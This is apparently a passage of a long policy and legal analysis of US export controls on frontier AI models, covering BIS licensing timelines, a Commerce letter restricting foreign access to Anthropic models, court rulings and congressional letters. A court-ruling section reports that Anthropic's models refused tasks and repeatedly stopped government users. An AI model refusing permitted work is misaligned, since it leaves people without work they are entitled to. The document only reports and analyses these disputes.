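Suppose an American developer applies for a licence to send a model's weights to a bank in Tokyo. The processing period starts when BIS enters the application in its licensing system. BIS then examines the item, the intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Under the regulations, BIS is to decide without other agencies where it can, but Defense, State and Energy may review any application they wish. These departments can also tell BIS which types of application they don't need to see.

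A department that reviews the application has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it recommends denial, it must explain why and cite both a statute and a regulation. BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection.

A case ends when the departments agree, but if they disagree, it can move up through three bodies that President Clinton set up or continued in Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995).

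| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 days | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority of assistant secretaries | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority of department heads | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
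| President | The President | 5 days to appeal | 90 |

The stages total 90 days, within which the government must resolve the application or refer it to the President. Clinton set no deadline for the President's decision. Some delays also don't count toward the 90 days, such as time spent checking the recipient's identity, seeking assurances from a foreign government or waiting for the applicant to supply information. The bank in Tokyo could therefore wait well over 90 days.

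The Operating Committee's chair, a Commerce civil servant, decides alone after hearing the departments' views. The chair can also hear the applicant in person. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, can appeal the decision to the Advisory Committee. The head of a department must sign any further appeal to the Review Board, which the Commerce Secretary chairs. Military and intelligence representatives attend these bodies without a vote.

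Congress changed the first level of dispute resolution for emerging technology by allowing the Operating Committee to settle these disputes by majority vote (section 4822 of the U.S. Code). Lutnick's letter of 12 June relied on the emerging-technology provision, so this rule could have applied to a dispute over a licence for Mythos 5. Commerce could then have lost by three votes to one before any political appointee was involved.

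Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, estimated in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1 per cent of applications reached it and that 5 to 10 per cent of those went on to the Advisory Committee, or about 5 to 10 in every 10,000 applications. Escalated cases usually involved a novel issue, doubts about one of the parties or an unclear rule. An application to export a frontier model could easily involve all three, so the average is a poor guide to how often such applications would cause a dispute.

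If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must notify the applicant within five days of deciding. The notice gives the legal basis, the considerations behind the decision as far as national security allows, any changes to the application that would make BIS reconsider, and the name of an official who can discuss the case. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The refusal becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS has changed its mind. The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

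### What an is-informed letter leaves out

Section 744.22(b) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules doesn't require the bureau to consult another department, collect written recommendations or give the company time to respond before sending it a letter. If the State Department thinks a letter will damage relations with an ally, it has no committee where it can contest the letter.

Anthropic therefore learned much less on 12 June than a company learns when BIS refuses it a licence, because the letter contained neither Lutnick's reasons nor the changes that would satisfy him.

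The comparison is limited because a letter creates a licence requirement and doesn't refuse a licence. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license". An application would have involved the other departments, because Section 4817 applies the procedures of Executive Order 12981 to such applications. The section also requires the Secretary to consider what the Director of National Intelligence reports about any threat. But public accounts describe negotiations between Anthropic and officials, not an application. If Anthropic had applied on the day of the letter, the departments' recommendations could have come as late as 21 July, three weeks after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

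The second letter, which listed the organisations approved for Mythos 5, functioned much like a licence. If there had been a licence application, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy could have reviewed the list and objected to any organisation on it. They had no formal right to do so because Lutnick instead made an exemption from his own earlier requirement.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials acted partly because they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this concern with the company. The licence procedure requires the Secretary to consider intelligence about who might obtain a model, whereas the letter procedure lets him decide whether to consider it. Hoefer also warns that one-off enforcement decisions can add up to something like a general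 rule before anyone has set out to design one. The other departments had no formal occasion to ask what precedent the letter would set.

### Kessler's account to Congress

Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. The committee's page for the hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), lists a notice but no transcript, so press reports are the main record of his answers.

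Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the action. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global. He attributed the action to "our evaluation," but when Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

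He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law didn't require one. For is-informed letters, he explained, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence. BIS may therefore consult other departments on some letters, but he did not say what would lead it to do so.

*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told the committee the June restrictions were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. If so, Commerce applied the restrictions before it had those standards.

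CAISI's part in the decision remains unclear. Anthropic reported that CAISI praised Fable 5's old and new safeguards. *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*, a blog post by the email-security company Paubox, mentions that CAISI stress-tested the new filters before Anthropic deployed them. CAISI does not appear to have published an account of what it tested, when, or what it told Lutnick.

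How to read Kessler's account depends on when CAISI judged the old safeguards strong. If it had done so by 12 June, Commerce must have based the letter on something else, such as the model's underlying abilities or intelligence about its users. If CAISI reached that view later, Commerce acted before its own testers had finished. A dated summary of CAISI's findings would settle the question without revealing how anyone bypassed the filters.

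According to Paubox, Lutnick described the end of the process on X by writing that Commerce and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That wording is stronger than the law's. Commerce had no power to approve the model's release to Americans and could only withdraw the licence requirement it had created for foreigners.

### The White House, the Treasury and the National Security Council

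Although there was no interagency review, officials outside Commerce were reportedly involved. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report based on unnamed officials, describes a meeting on the morning of 12 June about the model and the government's response. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials took part. Bessent and Cairncross were also among the officials who had tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

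None of those three officials has a vote on a licence application. The Treasury has no seat on the Operating Committee, the Advisory Committee or the Review Board, although each of these bodies can invite other departments to discuss matters that concern them. Officials from several parts of the government shaped the June decision, but those journalists have named did not come from the departments that Clinton chose to review exports.

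Their reasons may also have differed from Kessler's. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior administration official who blamed Anthropic's response to officials' concerns and said it had damaged the government's trust. CAISI's testers could not have made that judgement about Anthropic's management, and it would not necessarily apply to another developer with an equally capable model.

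In November, BIS described its new rule on remote access to AI chips as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the phrase as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also reports the attribution. Companies will have to apply to BIS for licences under the rule.

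The Treasury seems more important to AI export policy than its lack of a seat in the licensing process would suggest. Bessent was involved in the June decision, the Treasury helped write the November rule, and President Trump gave the department a leading part in designing the classified cyber benchmark. The November rule is about chips, so it is not direct evidence of who ordered the letter about Anthropic. The Treasury can legally have this influence because Congress gave the underlying power over exports to the President, who can consult whomever he likes.

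The role of the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced in October, is less clear. Neither Clinton's order nor part 750 as it stood in March 2026 gives such a body a vote on licences, and section 744.22(b) gives BIS the power to send letters. Unless the President or BIS changes those texts, the force can influence an export decision only through officials who already have the power to make it.

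Some officials see export controls as a way to influence developers generally. According to Stan (2026), Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told The Information in October that the controls could keep AI laboratories in line. He also ruled out Anthropic's return as a Pentagon supplier. The Defense Department has a right to review any licence application from Anthropic, so it could help decide whether a company with which it is in open dispute may sell abroad.

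### Does BIS have the staff to judge a model?

BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, and they oversee exports of everything from machine tools to software. In his prepared statement for the July hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), Kessler told the committee that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for the following increases:

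| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Kessler requested $11.7 million and 38 positions for the part of BIS that handles licences, to hire specialised engineers and technical experts. That is about one new technical or licensing post for every ten in enforcement. The experts would support enforcement cases with technical assessments and licensing determinations. Kessler did not mention Anthropic or the review of AI models in his statement, although the hearing's title referred to the "AI Arms Race".

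The request would probably help BIS catch chip smugglers more than it would help it assess models. Lutnick argued in April that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler's figures give this some support, since penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But finding that a model is safe to export brings in no fines, so this argument doesn't justify hiring the staff BIS would need to assess models.

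BIS can borrow expertise from CAISI, as Kessler said it did, but CAISI is small too. Its annual budget is about one-eighteenth of the $179 million increase that Kessler requested for enforcement. BIS also can't learn from CAISI's tests who is likely to get an account.

Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, have proposed a modest remedy, the BIS STRENGTH Act. It would let the bureau recruit specialists from outside the civil service, with up to 25 serving at once for no more than five years each, according to The Siasat Daily. They could make a real difference to AI work if BIS assigned most of them to it, but the reported terms don't reserve any posts for AI.

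### One decider or several

Speed is the best reason to let one department act alone. Lutnick's letter took effect on the day he signed it. Waiting 39 days for recommendations would be too slow if an intelligence agency learned that a foreign service was about to copy a model's weights.

A single decider should also make it clear whom to blame, but in June it didn't. Lutnick signed a letter after a White House meeting. Kessler answered for the letter in Congress and said the risk assessment came from CAISI. A legislator who thinks the decision was wrong still can't tell whether the fault lay in the testing, the intelligence or the judgement of senior officials.

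Consulting several departments brings in knowledge that a single department may lack. According to Kim, Defense considers how an export might strengthen a foreign military, Energy brings technical expertise on nuclear uses, and State considers relations with the recipient country. Commerce can point out when a buyer could easily get a substitute elsewhere, so that a refusal would hurt the American seller without stopping the buyer. Anthropic made this last argument about the outputs in the Amazon report. In a licence dispute, a department that agreed could have made the argument to a neutral chair.

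Kim also argues that giving each department equal weight stops any one of them from dominating. She was opposing a 2021 proposal in Congress that would have let a single agency's view prevail, and she rejected its premise that Commerce routinely ignored the Defense Department. She wrote that in the preceding years, departments had been unanimous in the vast majority of the cases she or her predecessors decided. She had run the process she was defending, and outsiders can't check her account because the committees meet in private and tell applicants the result but not the details of the discussion.

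That secrecy also limits the benefit of involving more agencies. If Defense, State and Energy had reviewed the Anthropic letter in private, officials might have made a better decision, but other developers would have known no more about the standard.

Sharing decisions among agencies helps protect an exporter from one hostile department, but it does little against a policy set by the White House. Several agencies vote on the Entity List, yet by July BIS had added nobody to it since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. Legis1, a congressional news service, reports that critics in both parties saw the freeze as a sign that enforcement came second to trade diplomacy with Beijing.

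Commerce could act quickly and still consult other agencies. A rule might let it send a letter immediately but require Defense, State and Energy to give written recommendations within, say, ten days of the letter. On that timetable, Lutnick would have had their views by 22 June, four days before he chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 again.

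## Is a private letter lawful, and can a court review it?

Lutnick broke no rule just by writing privately to one company. Section 4817 of title 50 provides for that kind of notice, as does BIS's military-intelligence rule. The legal objections to the June letters concern what Lutnick controlled, whom he covered and which steps he skipped. No court has ruled on these objections, and ECRA would have left a judge little room to do so.

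### Is hosted access an export?

When a hospital in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the provider's server sends back text. The model's weights and source code stay on the provider's computers. If the hospital receives nothing that export law covers, Commerce has no export to license.

BIS had reasoned in much the same way for years. In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power is not exporting, because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). BIS issued two more advisory opinions on cloud services in 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on all three opinions, which are still on BIS's website. In a 2016 rule, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

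Commerce can answer that the old opinions concerned ordinary computing. Someone who rents a server must supply the program, whereas a Fable 5 subscriber can use skills they may lack. Commerce could also argue that access amounts to release because a laboratory that asks Fable 5 enough questions can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers do this.

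The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn a subscription into a controlled release. It compares the subscription to object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work back from it to source code. The comparison is persuasive for foreign users inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export.

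Rozenshtein has suggested getting around the problem by treating each of the model's answers as technology. If a model writes out information that someone needs to build a controlled item, the provider has sent that information to the user, much as an engineer does by emailing a design file. This theory could support a control on particular answers, but it fits Lutnick's letter badly because he controlled the two models and named no items that their answers would help to build.

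The objection is weakest for Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, so a court that agreed with the objection might still have left the order in place for those engineers. Even then, Commerce would have had to show that a model is "technology" in the legal sense. According to Mayer Brown, it had never claimed this before June. The EAR's definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so the word is weak evidence that BIS had anything like Fable 5 in mind.

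A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. Judges usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not passed, since the sponsors may only want to clarify existing law. The government would have more difficulty explaining why BIS itself advocated for the bill, as WilmerHale reports, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute.

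Lutnick might have avoided the question by using a different power. A 2021 BIS rule also restricts "support" that Americans give to military-intelligence users, including services, even when no item moves. That rule would have let Commerce forbid Anthropic to serve the GRU, but it would not have covered the hospital. The Treasury's sanctions powers also reach services, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, and the statute behind most sanctions exempts informational materials.

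### A rule about listed countries

BIS wrote the military-intelligence rule for a short list of countries, and Lutnick applied it to the whole world. But the rule restricts who ultimately uses an item, regardless of where the exporter first sends it. For example, BIS can require a licence for a machine tool bound for Dubai if it expects the tool to end up with Russian military intelligence. Subscribers to a hosted model can disguise their location, so a government lawyer could argue that Russian military intelligence might gain access through any country.

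That argument explains why BIS may look beyond the listed countries, but not why every export to every foreign person carried an unacceptable risk, including exports to Anthropic's own Canadian or British staff. BIS may give notice only about "specific" exports, and an order covering all of them leaves that word with little meaning. The government could say the order was specific because it named one exporter and two models. A judge might accept this, since the rule doesn't define how specific BIS must be.

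The government also had a second legal ground, section 4817, which Congress did not limit to listed countries. An order too broad for the military-intelligence rule could therefore still stand if Commerce used section 4817 properly.

### Interagency work and public notice

Commerce may impose controls under section 4817(b) on technology that the government has identified under section 4817(a). Identification requires work by several agencies and public notice and comment. Kessler told Congress there had been no interagency review of the Anthropic letter, and the government did not ask for comments on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 before controlling them.

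The House members who questioned the order in June mistakenly cited section 4817(b)(2)(B) for the duty to give notice. That subparagraph concerns how strict a control should be. The duty to include a notice and comment period is in section 4817(a)(2)(C). The mistake does not weaken their argument, because Congress wrote that the process "shall" include this period.

Section 4817(b)(1) favours the government because it mentions interim controls, with notice to one person as an example. Congress is unlikely to have allowed a quick letter if officials first had to spend months collecting comments on the product. The government could add that it had already asked the public about the broader field. BIS invited comments on 14 categories of emerging technology, including artificial intelligence, in November 2018, and again in 2025 on the list entry for model weights.

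These facts offer less support than they first appear to. In 2018 BIS was still asking how to identify essential technologies and had not decided which AI systems qualified. By the time Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, BIS had promised not to enforce the 2025 entry. The phrase "interim controls" lets Commerce act before it has written a regulation, but the sentence still refers to technology that the agencies have identified. On the wording alone, the apparent lack of such an identification is probably the best objection to using section 4817. The government could defeat the objection by producing an earlier identification that covers models like these, but it has not published one.

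### Published software and informational materials

BIS doesn't control published software, and the Harvard Law Review essay considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, so in one sense Anthropic had made it available to the public.

The publication defence is hard to reconcile with the argument that there was no export. Anthropic offered the public access to Fable 5 but kept the weights private. If a subscription doesn't give the user the software, as Anthropic's side would argue to deny an export, then selling subscriptions doesn't publish the software either. Commerce, in turn, must argue that subscribers received enough of the model for an export but not enough for publication. It could point out that software counts as published only if people may pass it on freely, and that a subscriber can't pass on Fable 5. The defence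 fails altogether for Mythos 5, which only chosen partners could use.

A separate argument relies on the protection for informational materials that Congress included in section 4817. The protection has traditionally covered works such as books and films, and a model's answers might qualify because they are text. But the sanctions rules mostly protect works that already exist, and Fable 5 writes each answer on request. No court has decided whether such answers qualify. The argument also wouldn't apply to the half of Lutnick's order that was based on the military-intelligence rule.

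### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

In mid-November BIS released a rule that tests the same boundary between goods and services. A Chinese company that can't buy the most advanced American chips can rent time on them in another country. BIS had clear rules on selling the chips to such a company, but the rules on indirect access were less settled.

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence when someone knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) (National Law Review, 2026). The companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

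BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The trigger equals the combined TPP of roughly 760 H100s. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would need more than ten years to reach the old threshold of 10^26 operations, but about four months to match the training compute of DeepSeek V3. WilmerHale calls the trigger notably low. The Biden-era framework would have let companies export more than twice that TPP without a licence, as a low-volume order.

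A customer can't avoid the trigger by splitting its work between sites that share computing resources. Two linked data centres that each give it 7 million units count as 14 million. Some other features matter to the companies that run these centres:

- A foreign data centre needs permission if it starts giving restricted companies this much access after the chips have arrived.
- A data centre that already did so before publication has 90 days to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.
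- If a centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.
- Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt, provided that someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

BIS imposed a separate licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report each month.

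Formally, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is still controlling hardware. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys American chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer. US export law treats a new use within the same foreign country as an in-country transfer, so BIS doesn't have to claim that renting out computing time is itself an export. BIS took a similar approach in January 2026, when it made chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

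The same reasoning doesn't work for a model on a server in Virginia, because neither the chips nor the weights have left the United States. It would work better if the provider had copied the weights to a server in Frankfurt, since BIS could then license the copy as an export and treat a prohibited new use there as a transfer.

In practice, the November rule goes further than a control on hardware. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to claim power over the service itself, even when a non-American company provides it. The firm doubts that ECRA clearly supports every part of the rule, and notes that BIS told existing data centres to get licences without identifying the prohibition that makes a licence necessary. A court could uphold the rule because the chips are American without upholding the June order. But if it decided that BIS can't regulate rentals even of exported chips, Commerce would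 find it very hard to defend a control on access to a model that never left the country.

### What ECRA leaves for a court to decide

Most companies that challenge a federal order sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions. Under the APA, a judge can examine the agency's record and set aside a decision that is arbitrary, ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the evidence. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts work under ECRA from most of the APA, including its rules on judicial review and public comment, so a judge can't use the APA to review whether Lutnick had enough evidence. The notice duty in section 4817 still applies because it is in ECRA itself, but the exemption removes the usual way to enforce it.

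The leading case is Changji Esquel v. Raimondo, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2022. Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human-rights reasons. The court held that, because of the APA exemption, it could stop an agency only if the agency had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. It found that the company was unlikely to meet that test and refused to suspend the listing.

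A reasonable argument that Commerce misread ECRA is therefore not enough. The objection about hosted access depends on what "export" and "release" mean for a service that Congress did not mention, and the objection about listed countries depends on the meaning of "specific". Judges could think Commerce was wrong on both points and still find no clear prohibition. The notice duty comes closer to one because it is specific and mandatory, but the power to impose interim controls by letter gives the government a reasonable defense.

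In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, in Loper Bright v. Raimondo, that judges should interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The Court based that ruling on the APA's section on judicial review. ECRA is exempt from that section, so it is uncertain how much Loper Bright would help someone challenging an export control.

### Constitutional claims

Courts generally assume that Congress has not barred constitutional claims unless it clearly says so. An exporter can therefore still argue that an order violates the First Amendment or denies due process.

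Programmers challenged the encryption controls of the 1990s under the First Amendment. In Bernstein v. United States, a mathematician wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held two to one that the licensing system unlawfully restrained speech in advance. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not get prompt court review. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In Junger v. Daley, in 2000, the appeals court for several midwestern states held that source code is protected speech, but that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial enough reason.

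Those cases are a weak precedent for calling model weights speech. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but people don't read a model's trillion weights to learn ideas. A model's answers are more plausibly speech, and an American customer could claim a right to receive them. The government would reply that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers, regardless of the content of its answers. It could cite Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even expert advice to foreign terrorist groups and deferred to officials' judgement about the danger. The most useful part of the earlier cases for a developer is probably the objection in Bernstein to unlimited discretion, since Lutnick's letter stated no standard for getting a licence.

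Due process concerns whether the government told the company what it was accused of and let it respond. The government can argue that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, and that a security emergency allows it to act first and hear the company's response afterwards. Two courts recently considered this question in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### A thin security record in court

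On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in the Northern District of California decided *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The case concerned Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk under a procurement statute, section 3252 of title 10. The Administrative Procedure Act applied, so the judge could examine the government's record, which she called "slim".

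The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, which an official wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't reach a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government produced nothing to contradict this. In later filings, the government said real-time access was not its true concern and relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

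The judge found that only one of the department's reasons was specific to Anthropic, namely that it could not trust the company, largely because of what the company had told the press. She compared this claim with what officials were doing at the time. The day after the designation, the memo's author told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The government was also discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos in sensitive work.

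The judge also found procedural faults. The Secretary had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record contained only a statement to that effect and no discussion of alternatives. The department's regulations required a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but it came from the official negotiating the contract. She ruled that the government had broken the statute, retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She accepted that officials deserve deference on national security, but found no articulable basis for the fear of sabotage.

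A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under another statute. Two of the three judges found that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. Anthropic trains its models to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The California judge had given little weight to one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using an ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem.

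The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority explained that the California case concerned the risk that an "adversary" might subvert a system, which implies bad intent, while the other statute covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant harm, and said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was considering seeking further review.

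The judges also disagreed about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic had received prompt notice, reasons and a fair chance to respond. It attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal of a contract term the department considered essential, not to the company's public views. The California judge held that, without evidence of urgency, the government must warn a company before acting, disclose the unclassified material it relies on and allow a written reply.

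If Anthropic had sued over the June order, it could have used the California judge's approach to due process, but not her findings under the APA, because of ECRA's exemption from the APA. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no facts to rebut, and the company had already seen the Amazon report, so secrecy was a poor reason for not discussing it. But the government would have had a stronger claim to urgency than in the Pentagon dispute, since a way past Fable 5's safeguards existed and the public was using the model. That claim would have been weaker for Mythos 5, which only a few chosen partners had.

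A retaliation claim would probably have been weaker. Judges hearing constitutional claims can consider evidence from outside the agency's file, so Anthropic could have cited what officials told reporters about the company's attitude. But Lutnick acted the day after officials heard about Amazon's finding, which gives the government an explanation unrelated to Anthropic's speech. He also lifted the controls within weeks, while the dispute with the Pentagon continued.

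A company can also win such a case and remain restricted. In three earlier cases, including one brought by the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors and sent each decision back to the agency while leaving it in force. The California judge distinguished those cases and cancelled the designation because she found serious substantive errors.

### Legion's lawsuit

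The only known lawsuit over the June order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued on 23 June in the federal trial court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). Anthropic was not a party.

Legion was well placed to sue because the order applied directly to some of its staff. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company's developers included Canadian nationals working in Canada. If a customer had only American staff, the government could have argued that Anthropic, not Commerce, had chosen to switch the models off for everyone. The Next Web also reports that the order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, but a British government body would have struggled to claim rights under the US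 Constitution.

CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company can't regain competitive ground it loses while AI models are advancing so fast. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the government had exceeded ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the APA. ECRA's exemption would have been an immediate obstacle to the APA claim.

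Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. Legion had the model back, so lifting the controls almost certainly ended the case in practice, though no judge declared it moot. The lawsuit produced no rulings, including on whether hosted access is an export.

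Legion might have been able to continue its case. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it was too short to litigate and the same party is likely to face it again. An agency also can't always end a lawsuit by stopping the conduct that provoked it. The California judge relied on that principle when she granted Anthropic an injunction, because the government was still defending its actions. Lutnick had reserved the right to revisit the controls in his second letter, but the published quotations from his third letter don't include that reservation. But Legion would have had to spend money on a case that could no longer improve its access to Fable 5.

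The controls were so short-lived that any challenger would have struggled to get a ruling while they were in force. In the Pentagon dispute, the California judge issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court. If a judge had acted as quickly for Legion, the ruling would have come on 10 July, ten days after Lutnick withdrew the controls. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the parallel designation while it considered the case, and the designation had been in force for almost seven months when the court upheld it. A developer that receives another such letter will therefore depend on emergency relief, and would have to win it before a judge has seen much of the government's evidence.

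## Must the executive report to the legislature and follow stated procedures?

Courts have little room to review decisions under ECRA, so Congress is the main outside check on how officials use the act. On 3 August 2026 five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials about the restrictions on American AI models. In the letter, which Sen. Schiff's office (2026) published, they argue that when the executive uses power delegated from Congress, "it is essential that it keep Congress fully apprised of its actions and procedures", which is much more than current law requires.

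### Two letters from Congress

Four House members had already sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, six days after his first letter to Anthropic. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, lists them as Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. The two groups asked much the same questions.

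| Subject | The senators' requests | The House members' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How officials decide that a model is risky enough to restrict | The factual basis for the risk, the tests behind it, and whether other models have the same ability |
| Authority | The legal powers officials intend to use, including for changes they ask for informally | Every statute and rule behind the June letter, and whether Commerce followed the required process |
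| Officials | Who evaluates models, who decides, and whether outside experts can take part | Who prepared the evaluation, and who can restore access |
| Remedies | Notice, a chance to submit evidence, deadlines and appeal, plus protection for users who pose no risk | When Commerce first raised its concerns, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem |
| Lifting | Criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions | Criteria and timing for withdrawing the requirement, restoring public access or granting a licence |

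The House members also asked in their letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers or planned to. They had to ask because BIS isn't required to announce such letters.

The senators asked what law allows officials to request changes informally and how officials keep a record of these requests. This matters because if an official suggests a stricter filter and mentions export controls, a developer may comply before there is any order to report. OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-5.6 after an informal request.

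Finally, they asked for an assessment of whether the restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. This is thin evidence, since a share price can rise for many reasons, but ECRA does tell officials to consider the economic effects of their controls.

The House members asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to arrange a classified roundtable. The senators gave officials 30 days and accepted that part of the answer might be classified. No reply to either letter appears to be public, though officials may have answered privately. Kessler answered one of the House members' questions in July, when he confirmed in testimony that there had been no interagency review. Press accounts of the hearing include no answer about the evidence or the criteria for lifting the restrictions.

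Officials can ignore such letters without breaking any law. S&P Global reported that Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked Kessler at the July hearing why BIS had not acted on a letter that four committee chairmen had sent nine months earlier about other high-risk technologies.

### What the law already requires

Congress has written four relevant reporting duties into ECRA. Lutnick's letter of 12 June clearly falls under only one of them.

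| Duty | Who receives the report | Timing | Does an is-informed letter trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain amendments to the EAR | Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees | Before the amendment | No |
| Annual report on ECRA | Congress | By 31 December, on the preceding fiscal year | Only indirectly |
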